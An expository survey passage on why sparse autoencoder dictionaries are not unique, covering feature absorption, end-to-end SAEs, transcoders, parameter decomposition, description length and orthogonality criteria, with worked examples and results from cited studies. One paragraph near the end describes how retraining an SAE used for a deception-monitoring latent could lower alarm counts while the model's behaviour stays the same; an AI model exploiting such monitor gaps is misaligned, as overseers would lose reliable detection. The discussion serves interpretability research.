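The downstream terms in both versions fail to distinguish between the parent-child dictionaries in the worked example. These dictionaries all give the same reconstruction, so they have the same KL term and the same errors in later layers. Only the L1 penalty differs, and it favours full absorption, as it does in an ordinary SAE.

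End-to-end training changes which features the SAE needs to represent. If no later unit uses $b$, one "dog" latent is enough and the child latent disappears. If the later layers use only $a-b$, the SAE needs only a latent for dogs of other breeds. End-to-end training can therefore remove a distinction that the network doesn't use, but if the network uses the distinction, this training can't determine which of the two ways of describing it is right.

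Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small. The table compares three at layer 6 that damage the network's predictions by similar amounts:

| What the SAE has to match | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in the network's loss | Similar atoms with another seed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 | Yes |
| The output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 | No |
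| The output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 | Yes |

At equal L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE increased the loss by less than 45% of the increase caused by the ordinary SAE. Much of what an ordinary SAE reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on next-token prediction. The end-to-end SAEs scored no worse on automated interpretability, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

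The last column shows a new ambiguity. An SAE that only has to match the output can do so through a path in the later layers that the network itself doesn't use. For example, suppose the output is the sum of two units, one reading $a$ and the other reading a perpendicular direction $e$ that never occurs in the data. A latent along $e$ with weight 1 then produces the same output as one along $a$. The atom $(a+e)/\sqrt2$ gives an even lower loss because it produces that output with a weight of only 0.71. End-to-end training would therefore favor this atom, although the network never produces an activation in that direction.

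Something like this probably happened in GPT-2. The SAEs trained on output alone had much larger errors in later layers than ordinary SAEs, and two seeds produced quite different atoms. Adding the later activations to the loss restored agreement between seeds and brought the errors in the last layers close to those of an ordinary SAE. In the example with $e$, this would work because the two units would no longer have the right values individually. But the added loss terms exclude false routes by requiring the SAE to match more activations, so they can't distinguish between dictionaries that give the same reconstruction.

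The atoms of the end-to-end SAEs were also further apart. The average cosine similarity between an atom and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower for SAEs trained on output alone than for ordinary SAEs, and 0.04 lower when the loss included later activations. Braun and colleagues interpret this as less feature splitting. Less absorption could have the same effect, so we can't tell from this measure whether the atoms for parent features kept firing when child features were present.

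### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the state between two steps of a computation, while a *transcoder* describes a step itself. The transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each token separately) and predicts the layer's output as a sparse sum of atoms. Its loss is the squared error in the predicted output plus a sparsity term. A *cross-layer transcoder* has latents that read at one layer and contribute to the outputs of several later ones.

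The same ambiguity appears in a layer's outputs. Let $v$ be the layer's output for a labrador and $u$ its output for a dog of any other breed, with no output when there is no dog. One dictionary is $\{u, v\}$, with one active latent per dog. Another is $\{u, v-u\}$, in which the "dog" latent $u$ fires on every dog and the latent $v-u$ adds a correction for labradors. If two latents may be active at once, both dictionaries reconstruct the outputs exactly, as do all the mixtures in between, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. A penalty on the number of active latents favours $\{u, v\}$.

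Still, a transcoder gives information that an SAE doesn't. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, the layer's effects for labradors and for other dogs have nothing in common that a "dog" latent could represent. If $v$ contains $u$, the layer has the same effect for labradors as for other dogs, plus an additional one. This applies to only one layer, and another might treat the same pair differently.

Sparse connections between transcoders don't single out one dictionary either. A fully absorbed dictionary has encoder rows along $b$ and $a-b$, the directions in the bottom row of the table of connections. The true pair's encoder rows, $a$ and $b$, are those in the top row. Suppose an early transcoder writes the parent and child into the residual stream and a later one reads them. There are two connections if both transcoders have the true pair or both have the absorbed pair, and three if they differ.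 Minimising connections therefore favours matching dictionaries in neighbouring transcoders, but doesn't favour the true pair over the absorbed one.

A *crosscoder* uses one code for several layers. Each latent has a separate atom for every layer, and the loss sums the layers' reconstruction errors. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are present at two layers, with directions $a_1, b_1$ and $a_2, b_2$. Stacking these vectors gives $A = (a_1, a_2)$ and $B = (b_1, b_2)$. The stacked activations are again $0$, $A$ and $A+B$, as in the worked example but with longer vectors, so an L1 penalty still favours absorption, now in both layers at once. A crosscoder can show that a feature persists across layers, but the absorbed feature would persist too.

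The *local interaction basis*, a method from 2024, is designed to produce sparse connections directly. It transforms the activations of neighbouring layers so that each direction in one layer affects few directions in the next, as measured by derivatives between the layers. This addresses the missing assumption more explicitly than output matching does. But if the directions at both ends of a connection can vary, the method can represent the true pair at both layers or the absorbed pair at both, with equally few connections. Only its other conditions can then favour one pair over the other. A change of basis also yields at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, whereas the dictionaries discussed here usually have many more atoms.

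Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared transcoders trained in different ways on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They measured agreement between seeds as the average cosine between each atom and its closest counterpart in the other run:

| | Trained to match each layer | Trained to match the network's output |
|---|---|---|
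| Transcoder | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs. Matching only the final output leaves more freedom, and different runs reach different solutions. Another test suggests how transcoders use this freedom. When each transcoder received the original network's activations, the best set trained for this condition increased the loss by only 0.18, but the increase was about 2.9 to 3.5 when each received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained with such errors failed in the opposite test. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors rather than simply approximating what each layer does.

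### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version and cites the apparent failure of sparse dictionaries to find canonical units as one motivation. The method divides the weights into components that must sum to the original weights, and it aims to keep each component simple and to need as few of them as possible on any input.

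The attribution-based version estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps the highest-scoring ones active. The later *stochastic* version works with smaller pieces and learns to predict which ones are needed for a given input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that this made the method less sensitive to its settings and better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models.

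The 2026 version is the first in this line to cover a full language model. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*,

$$W \approx \sum_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction that a subcomponent reads and $u_i$ the direction that it writes. A separate network assigns each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 on each input. Those with an importance of 0 must be removable wholly, partly and in any combination without changing the output. Training checks this with random removals and with removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. Further terms penalise the total importance and subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

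This is a much stricter use of interventions than removing one latent and looking at the result, but it doesn't break the parent-child tie. In the plane of $a$ and $b$, any matrix $W$ satisfies

$$W = (Wa)(a - tb)^\top + W(b + ta)\,b^\top$$

for every $t$. The directions that the two subcomponents read, $a-tb$ and $b$, are the SAE's encoder rows from the worked example. They write $Wa$ and $W(b+ta)$, which is what the matrix does to the corresponding atoms. The split therefore has the same free parameter as the dictionary, even though the subcomponents always add up to the original weights.

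The demand for safe removal does not rule out absorption either. At $t=1$, the "dog" subcomponent reads $a-b$, which gives exactly zero on a labrador, so removing it there to any degree has no effect and it counts as unimportant. Minimality therefore favours full absorption for the same reason as L0 does in an SAE. If the child's strength varies, however, the absorbed split can need both subcomponents, as it does on $a+0.5b$, so its advantage again depends on the range of the weights.

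Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their method avoids feature splitting in principle. If several subcomponents in the same plane each specialised in one activation, those meant to be inactive would still respond to the others' activations, and switching them on would spoil the output. This argument works against a lookup table with one subcomponent per activation, because a plane has room for only two subcomponents that never interfere with each other. But it doesn't rule out absorption, which needs only two, one for labradors and one for other dogs.

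The penalty on frequent use can favour this division even when the layer does not distinguish between breeds. Suppose the matrix reads only $a$. A single subcomponent can handle all breeds, or one reading $a-b$ can handle the other breeds while one reading $b$ handles labradors. The total importance is the same in both cases. On 1,000 inputs, the frequency penalty is $250\log_2 251 \approx 1{,}993$ for the single subcomponent and $200\log_2 201 + 50\log_2 51 \approx 1{,}814$ for the pair. This calculation assumes fixed weights and perpendicular features, and does not show how often training finds such a solution.

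The experiments show less splitting among subcomponents than among transcoder latents. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas almost every transcoder latent was in use. Splitting should also leave a latent or subcomponent with more than one close match in a larger decomposition. They found this for 57% of the latents in a small transcoder but only 2.7% of the subcomponents.

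The stable count is good evidence that the method doesn't fill spare capacity with ever narrower subcomponents. The 2.7% is weaker evidence for this, because many subcomponents may have had no match at all, so few could have had two. A match required a cosine above 0.5, and across seeds the average cosine between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart was only 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. The stable count also doesn't show that the method uses the same subcomponents each time.

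Agreement between seeds was a little better than for transcoders trained on the network's output, but much worse than for those trained layer by layer. Bushnaq and colleagues don't treat this as a decisive failure. They doubt that a single correct decomposition must exist, and think a whole space of decompositions might satisfy their conditions equally well.

The decomposition also doesn't fully meet those conditions yet. Its KL divergence from the original network was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful way to remove unimportant subcomponents, and 40 after 320 steps. Stricter training might therefore rule out some of the alternatives, but not the $t=1$ solution above, which matches the original network exactly however its unimportant subcomponents are removed.

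### The shape of a latent's effects

One might still prefer latents that have the same effect wherever they fire. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measure how common such latents are. They remove one latent from the SAE's reconstruction in many contexts and record how the scores of all next tokens change. Each context gives one vector of changes, and these vectors form a cloud. If the vectors all point the same way, the latent has one consistent effect. Otherwise the cloud may lie along a line in both directions, divide into groups, fill a low-dimensional space, or have no clear structure.

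At the SAE's own layer, removing latent $j$ always changes the reconstruction by $-z_jd_j$, which has a fixed direction, so any spread in the cloud comes from later layers. Hoang and colleagues tested three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared latents involved in recalling a city's country with latents active in tasks such as copying a word from the prompt or applying a made-up rule.

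| | Country recall | Copying, rules and translation |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with enough contexts to analyse | 10,632 | 239 |
| Latents with a single consistent direction | 25 | 3 |

Between 14% and 36% of the country latents had some low-dimensional structure, depending on the SAE. Effects in the other tasks were nearly always diffuse or fitted no category. This makes sense for copying, since the affected token changes with the word being copied. Removing nine of these latents from a TopK SAE still reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, compared with 94% after removing similar random latents.

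Single directions may be scarce partly because the definitions were strict. More than half of the country latents with enough contexts received no geometric label. Even so, the results make it hard to define a true feature as one with a fixed effect on the output, because few latents would qualify and many that clearly influence the network's answers would be excluded.

Hoang and colleagues classify latents by their effects, but they don't use the effects to regroup latents or to choose between dictionaries. A criterion that rewards consistent effects could again favour absorption. Suppose one later unit responds to $a$ ("dog") and another only when $a$ and $b$ ("labrador") are both present, and each raises the score of a different token. With the true pair of latents, removing "dog" changes one token's score for other breeds and two tokens' scores for labradors, so the direction of the effect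 varies. With full absorption, the "dog" latent fires only on other breeds and always has the same effect, and so does the "labrador" latent.

### Non-unique explanations of a whole network

A dictionary is usually only one step towards explaining how a network computes something, so the complete explanation might be unique even if the dictionary isn't. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

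They searched in two directions. In the first, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answer when the rest is removed, and then for logic gates that fit what the neurons in each circuit do. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing an intermediate value had exactly the effect it would have in the algorithm. They found 159 such mappings, including perfect ones for both algorithms.

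The second search is especially relevant to downstream computation because it tests explanations by intervening on internal states. The explanations it accepted all predicted the outcomes of those interventions perfectly, but they differed on which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations across many networks rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches starting from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest explanation didn't leave just one either.

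These totals shouldn't be extrapolated to language models, because tiny networks trained on one logic gate may have an unusual amount of freedom, and because two explanations count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The decline with additional tasks suggests that a network trained on more tasks may allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues partly addressed the question of size by testing a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

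Yavuz also found alternatives in pretrained language models, using two-step questions. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step into the full question, which often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone.

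Alternative explanations were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases below a certain margin, compared with 4 of 13 above it. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the difference only suggests that confident answers have fewer interchangeable causes. Neurons are fixed units that don't have to be learned, so using them removes the ambiguity of the dictionary. Several explanations still remain, so even a unique dictionary would not guarantee a unique account of what the network does with it.

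## Description length, orthogonality and other criteria for choosing a dictionary

If neither the activations nor the later layers determine a unique dictionary, a researcher can still choose one by a general rule, such as preferring the shortest description or orthogonal atoms. The worked example is a useful test for such rules. A good rule should select the true pair $\{a, b\}$, and not only because someone built the hierarchy into it.

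### The shortest description

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) judge an SAE by how well it compresses activations. Its *description length* is the total number of bits needed to send someone a set of activations, by sending the decoder once and then one code per activation. Among SAEs with an acceptable reconstruction error, they choose the one with the smallest description length.

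A rough upper limit on the length of one code is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m),$$

where each non-zero weight takes $B$ bits, plus $\log_2 m$ bits to say which of the $m$ latents it belongs to. For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit weights, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly takes 5,376 bits at the same precision, though without the SAE's reconstruction error.

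A sparser SAE usually needs more latents to reach the same error. L0 alone rewards this trade without limit, while description length charges for the extra latents. In the formula the charge is small, however. A lookup table with one atom for each of 300 million activations would need only about 35 bits per code. What makes it expensive is the decoder, since each atom costs 5,376 bits to send, as much as the activation it replaces. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the decoder's cost as negligible for large datasets, which is reasonable only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. (They give 13,993 bits per token for a table covering every possible text of 128 tokens, but their own formula gives about 2,006.)

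Among SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, with different widths and sparsities but the same reconstruction error, an intermediate SAE gave the shortest description. Its atoms looked like pen strokes. Wider and sparser SAEs had atoms close to whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. So description length can pick out a sensible dictionary size, at least on simple images.

Later work applies description length to other choices. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses it to compare 288 image-model dictionaries that differ in width, sparsity and the number of dimensions each feature may occupy. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) replaces the L1 penalty with one that concentrates activity on fewer atoms, and argues that this shortens the total description. Penalizing the number of atoms would discourage spare latents,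 but it can't distinguish the true pair from the absorbed pair, because both have two atoms.

### Bits for a parent and a child

In the worked example all weights are fixed, so the friend only needs to know which latents fire. If a latent fires with probability $p$, this takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The "dog" latent fires on 25% of inputs in the true pair and on 20% in the absorbed pair, and the "labrador" latent fires on 5% in both.

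| How the message describes the latents | True pair | Absorbed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent separately | 1.098 bits | 1.008 bits |
| Both latents together | 0.992 bits | 0.992 bits |

Separate coding favours absorption whenever $2p - c < 1$, where $p$ and $c$ are the probabilities that the parent and child fire. This condition holds for every parent that fires on at most half of the inputs. The rough formula also favours absorption, which would save about 1.08 bits per input at the GPT-2 example's 21.6 bits per active latent.

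The advantage disappears if the message can use the dependence between the latents. With the true pair, you first send whether "dog" fires, then the "labrador" latent's state only if it does. With the absorbed pair, you first send whether "labrador" fires, then the "dog" latent's state only if it doesn't. Both messages take 0.992 bits on average. The lengths must be equal because an exact dictionary with one code per activation only relabels the activations, so the best joint code takes as many bits as describing the activations themselves.

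Ayonrinde and colleagues reach a different conclusion for the same kind of pair, "animal" and "bird". They code the nested latents using their dependence but code the mutually exclusive ones separately, and they find that the nested version is always shorter. In the worked example, this gives 0.992 bits for the nested pair and 1.008 for the mutually exclusive pair. If the two coding schemes were swapped, the mutually exclusive pair would be shorter by 0.106 bits. The result therefore depends on the coding scheme, and the description length criterion doesn't specify which scheme to use.

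They treat the pairs differently because of *independent additivity*, the requirement that people can understand latents separately and add up the explanations. They allow trees because each child has a single path to its root, so a person can understand a tree as one unit. That may be true, but it is a claim about human readers and needs evidence. For example, "a dog, but not a labrador" isn't obviously harder to understand than "a dog, and in particular a labrador".

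The criterion is more useful against composed latents. Suppose rain and umbrellas are each present on 20% of inputs. If they are independent, separate coding takes 1.444 bits with two latents and 1.511 bits with a third latent for the combination, so it favours the two true features. L0 would favour the third latent whether or not the features are correlated. Separate coding also favours the third latent once the correlation exceeds about 0.29. In the earlier example, where both features occur together on 10% of inputs, three latents take 1.407 bits, compared with 1.444 for two. Joint coding again doesn't distinguish between the dictionaries, since it takes 1.357 bits for either.

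### Economy in atoms and active latents

Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem that doesn't fix the dictionary's size and sparsity in advance. Suppose a true dictionary of $M$ atoms reproduces every activation exactly, with at most $K$ atoms active at a time. They call a rival dictionary with $m$ atoms, at most $k$ of them active, *efficient* if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has the same size and sparsity, $m = M$ and $k = K$;
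- it is sparser, $k < K$, whatever its size;
- it is smaller and less than twice as dense, $m < M$ and $k < 2K$.

Both dictionaries must have atoms of length 1 and non-negative weights. Small groups of atoms also can't nearly cancel. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, a rival dictionary $B$ must satisfy $\|Bv\|_2 \ge \gamma\|v\|_2$ for every $v$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and the true dictionary must satisfy the same condition for every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries.

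By Theorem 1, if the true codes are *$K$-rich*, every efficient dictionary that reproduces all activations exactly is the true one, up to the order of its atoms. No exact dictionary can be sparser than the true one, and any smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many atoms. The result is strong because it doesn't assume that the dictionary has the right number of atoms.

A single parent–child pair of features breaks the richness condition. The condition requires that, for every set $S$ of $K$ features, the true codes that use only features in $S$ do not all lie in a finite union of proper subspaces of the $K$-dimensional space belonging to $S$. Suppose $K = 3$ and $S$ contains "labrador", "French" and "question", but not "dog". A labrador never occurs without "dog", so every code that uses only features in $S$ has a zero for "labrador" and lies in the plane of the other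 two features. The same problem arises for any child feature, because the theorem concerns dictionaries with more than $K$ atoms, so there is always a set of $K$ features that contains the child but not its parent.

Two features that never occur together also violate the condition. If $S$ contains "labrador" and "poodle", one of their two weights is zero in every code, so all the codes lie in the union of two proper subspaces. Correlated features still satisfy the condition as long as every combination sometimes occurs with freely varying weights.

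In the nested case, the theorem's conclusion itself is false. Changing the child's atom from $b$ to the atom given by a slightly negative $t$ keeps the reconstruction exact and doesn't change the size or sparsity, so the new dictionary is efficient but differs from the true one. The new dictionary also meets the condition on $\gamma$, unless the true one only just meets it. The theorem also doesn't exclude larger dictionaries with the same $K$.

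### Right angles between parent and child

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose that the vector for "bird" should consist of the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it. The reason, as Nava and Wyart (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, is that steering a model from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal it mentions but not the probability that it mentions an animal. Park and colleagues report evidence for this rule in Gemma, using 957 WordNet concepts.

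In the worked example, this geometry contains both candidate atoms. The vector for the whole concept "labrador" is $a+b$, and the refinement is $b$. Orthogonality fixes $t$ only if we also require the child's atom to be the refinement. The condition is then

$$a^\top(b + ta) = t = 0,$$

which selects the true pair and excludes negative values of $t$ as well.

This works because the example was built from perpendicular directions. If the true child direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the parent, the rule selects $t = -0.3$. The child's atom then loses its real overlap with "dog", and the parent's weight on labradors rises from 1 to 1.3 to compensate. If a network has more features than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, although most accidental overlaps should be much smaller than 0.3.

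Like the tree norm, the rule doesn't determine which direction is the parent's. The atoms $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ are perpendicular and reconstruct the worked example exactly with non-negative codes, but they make the labrador direction the general one. L0 favours the true pair only if labradors are less than half of all dogs. Whether two atoms are perpendicular also depends on the choice of inner product. Park and colleagues define their own version of "perpendicular", and any two atoms with different directions are perpendicular under some inner product.

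A later paper, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the orthogonality and shapes Park and colleagues describe appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. If unrelated concepts also have this geometry, it isn't evidence that one concept is the parent of another.

Nava and Wyart find that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust, but explain it by word statistics. They observe that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. For word embeddings computed from such co-occurrences, they prove that the leading directions first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then progressively finer ones. They find the same pattern in the output vectors of Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much simpler system. The approximate right angles therefore need no special mechanism for hierarchies. In their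 theory, when two branches such as animals and plants have the same shape, the direction that splits birds from fish is as strong as the one that splits flowers from trees, so the statistics determine the plane the two directions span but not the directions themselves.

Dictionaries usually describe activations inside the network, whereas Park and colleagues studied the unembedding layer, the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out this limit and adds that their method can't handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an instance of "baseball player". Orthogonality in the unembedding layer is only indirect support for imposing orthogonality on an SAE at layer 12.

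### Data that break the tie

A researcher can look for new inputs instead of adding a preference. If two features always occur together in the original data, a single input containing only one of them may be enough to reject a dictionary. For example, if the child's direction $b$ occurs alone, the true pair reconstructs it exactly, while the absorbed pair leaves half of its squared length unexplained. Reconstruction error doesn't rule out negative values of $t$, since a dictionary with $t=-1$ can write $b$ as $a + (b-a)$, but that takes two active latents where the true pair needs one.

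Such inputs work better as a test than as a small addition to the training data, where an L1 penalty can still produce some absorption.

Tie-breaking text for brackets is easy to write by leaving one bracket open, but it may mislead because the network could respond to the punctuation error with an additional feature. Text that mentions umbrellas without rain is also easy to find. Dogs and labradors are harder to separate because labradors are dogs by definition, so any text about a labrador is also about a dog. "Labrador" also occurs in "the Labrador Sea", but the network may use a different feature there, which wouldn't help to locate the one for the breed. Even a sentence that denies that labradors are dogs mentions dogs. Spelling has the same problem, since "short" always starts with "s" and a misspelling would probably reach the model as different tokens.

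Logic constrains the labels, but a network's weights may vary more than the labels suggest. A text could emphasise what is specific to labradors while activating "dog" only weakly. Because the range of the weights limits $t$, an input on which the child is ten times as strong as the parent would restrict it to $t \le 0.1$, even if the child never appears without the parent.

Changing how common the existing inputs are, for example by including more or fewer labradors, does not change which dictionaries reconstruct the data, although it may change which one a penalty favours.

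### Choosing by task

Perhaps nobody needs a single dictionary, and researchers should choose one by task, as Leask and colleagues advise. The worked example shows how the best choice can depend on the aim:

| Aim, using a single latent or atom | Suitable value of $t$ |
|---|---|
| Detect every dog at full strength | 0 or below |
| Detect labradors | any |
| Make a dog more like a labrador without adding more "dog" | 0 |
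| Add a labrador to an activation without a dog | 1 |

On this view, the absorbed pair is as legitimate as the true one, and the choice between them depends on the task. But Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't show which dictionary size suits a given task. Finding out requires a test with known answers, which people don't have when they use SAEs to discover unexpected behaviour.

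In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of one latent per concept. They define a concept as a set of inputs. A latent defines the set of inputs on which it fires, and several latents together define the set on which they all fire. A concept may then involve several latents, and a latent may be involved in several concepts.

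They organise these relations with a *concept lattice*. For a set of inputs $A$, let $f(A)$ be the set of latents that fire on every input in $A$. For a set of latents $M$, let $g(M)$ be the set of inputs on which every latent in $M$ fires. Then $g(f(A))$ is the smallest set containing $A$ that the latents can describe. The lattice consists of the sets $A$ for which $g(f(A)) = A$, ordered by inclusion.

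The true pair gives a chain from all inputs to dogs to labradors. With the absorbed pair, no latent fires on every dog, so the round trip from "dogs" leads back to all inputs. The lattice then has separate branches for labradors and other dogs, but none for dogs in general. Full absorption therefore changes the lattice, but every $t$ below 1 gives the same chain as the true pair. The latents fire on the same inputs in all those cases, and the lattice shows only how their firing patterns relate, which doesn't determine their atoms.

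Zhang and colleagues applied this to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using nested groups of tokens, such as those starting with "st" within those starting with "s". For each group, they chose the latent that fires on the fewest tokens while covering at least 70% of the group. Of 58,104 nested pairs of groups, only 0.8% had latents nested in the same way. For 39% of pairs, the same latent was chosen for both groups, and for 29%, neither latent's set of tokens contained the other's. The "tw" latent's tokens often fell within the "w" latent's, because many latents respond to a letter near the start of a word and not only to the first letter.

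The 0.8% figure comes from a strict measure, and 78–98% of the smaller groups still lay within the larger group's latent. More surprisingly, almost all absorbing latents fired on many tokens outside the parent's letter, about half of their total, so they weren't strictly children of the letter latent. Absorption in these SAEs looks more like overlap between the model's own concepts than the neat nesting in the worked example.

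Other evidence suggests that a network's concepts form something richer than a tree. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts which concepts include others by comparing their projections onto attribute directions, and its predictions match WordNet with an F1 of up to 0.77 for animals. This supports an ordering of concepts in the model's embeddings. But the ordering doesn't help choose between dictionaries, because "labrador" comes below "dog" whichever atom a dictionary uses for it.

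### The need for a fixed reference

Choosing a dictionary by task is less satisfactory when people have to rely on a result after the task is over. Suppose a company uses an SAE latent for deception to monitor a model, and later retrains the SAE. If the new latent doesn't fire on some cases because more specific latents cover them, the number of alarms can fall even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Scientific claims have a similar problem: if one SAE has a latent for all dogs and another doesn't, at most one of them can correctly show whether the network has a general concept of a dog.

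Researchers could choose a reference dictionary by convention, as geographers did with the prime meridian. They would publish one SAE's weights and report all measurements in terms of its latents. This would make results comparable, but an inactive latent still wouldn't reliably show that its feature is absent, because the agreed dictionary may have feature absorption.

Another answer is to claim only what all equally good dictionaries share. For $t$ from 0 to 1, every dictionary in the worked example has an atom along $a$ and a latent that fires exactly on labradors, and its two latents together always supply the full amount of "dog". The dictionaries differ in the child's atom and in how strongly the "dog" latent fires on labradors, so claims about either would need further evidence. Finding what the dictionaries share is easy for one pair but much harder when each has thousands of latents.

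Zhang and Wang (2026) argue most directly that a common reference is needed, in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They say that attributing a model's answer to certain latents requires a set of basic units in which the explanation makes sense. They call this an *atomic interpretable unit basis* and derive five requirements from it. Each concept should have one latent, every concept should be covered, each latent should represent one concept, no latent should be unused, and only a few latents should be active at once.

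The first four requirements amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, so they depend on the list of concepts. The true pair matches the list "dog" and "labrador", while the absorbed pair matches the list "labrador" and "other dog". Zhang and Wang accept that someone has to fix the concepts at a stated level of detail, and that nobody has the full list for a language model. Their framework also assumes an ideal number of concepts for each layer but provides no way to find it. With fewer latents than that number, an SAE has to omit or mix concepts, and with more it has to duplicate them or leave latents unused.

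Zhang and Wang weight latents by *dominance*, which they define as a latent's share of the total activity on an input. The SAEs they evaluated had thousands of latents, but the ten most frequently active had a median share of 7.8%, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The dominant latents were also systematically harder to interpret and more often had near-duplicates. An average over all latents can hide this, so an SAE may score well even when the latents that contribute most to its explanations are among its worst.
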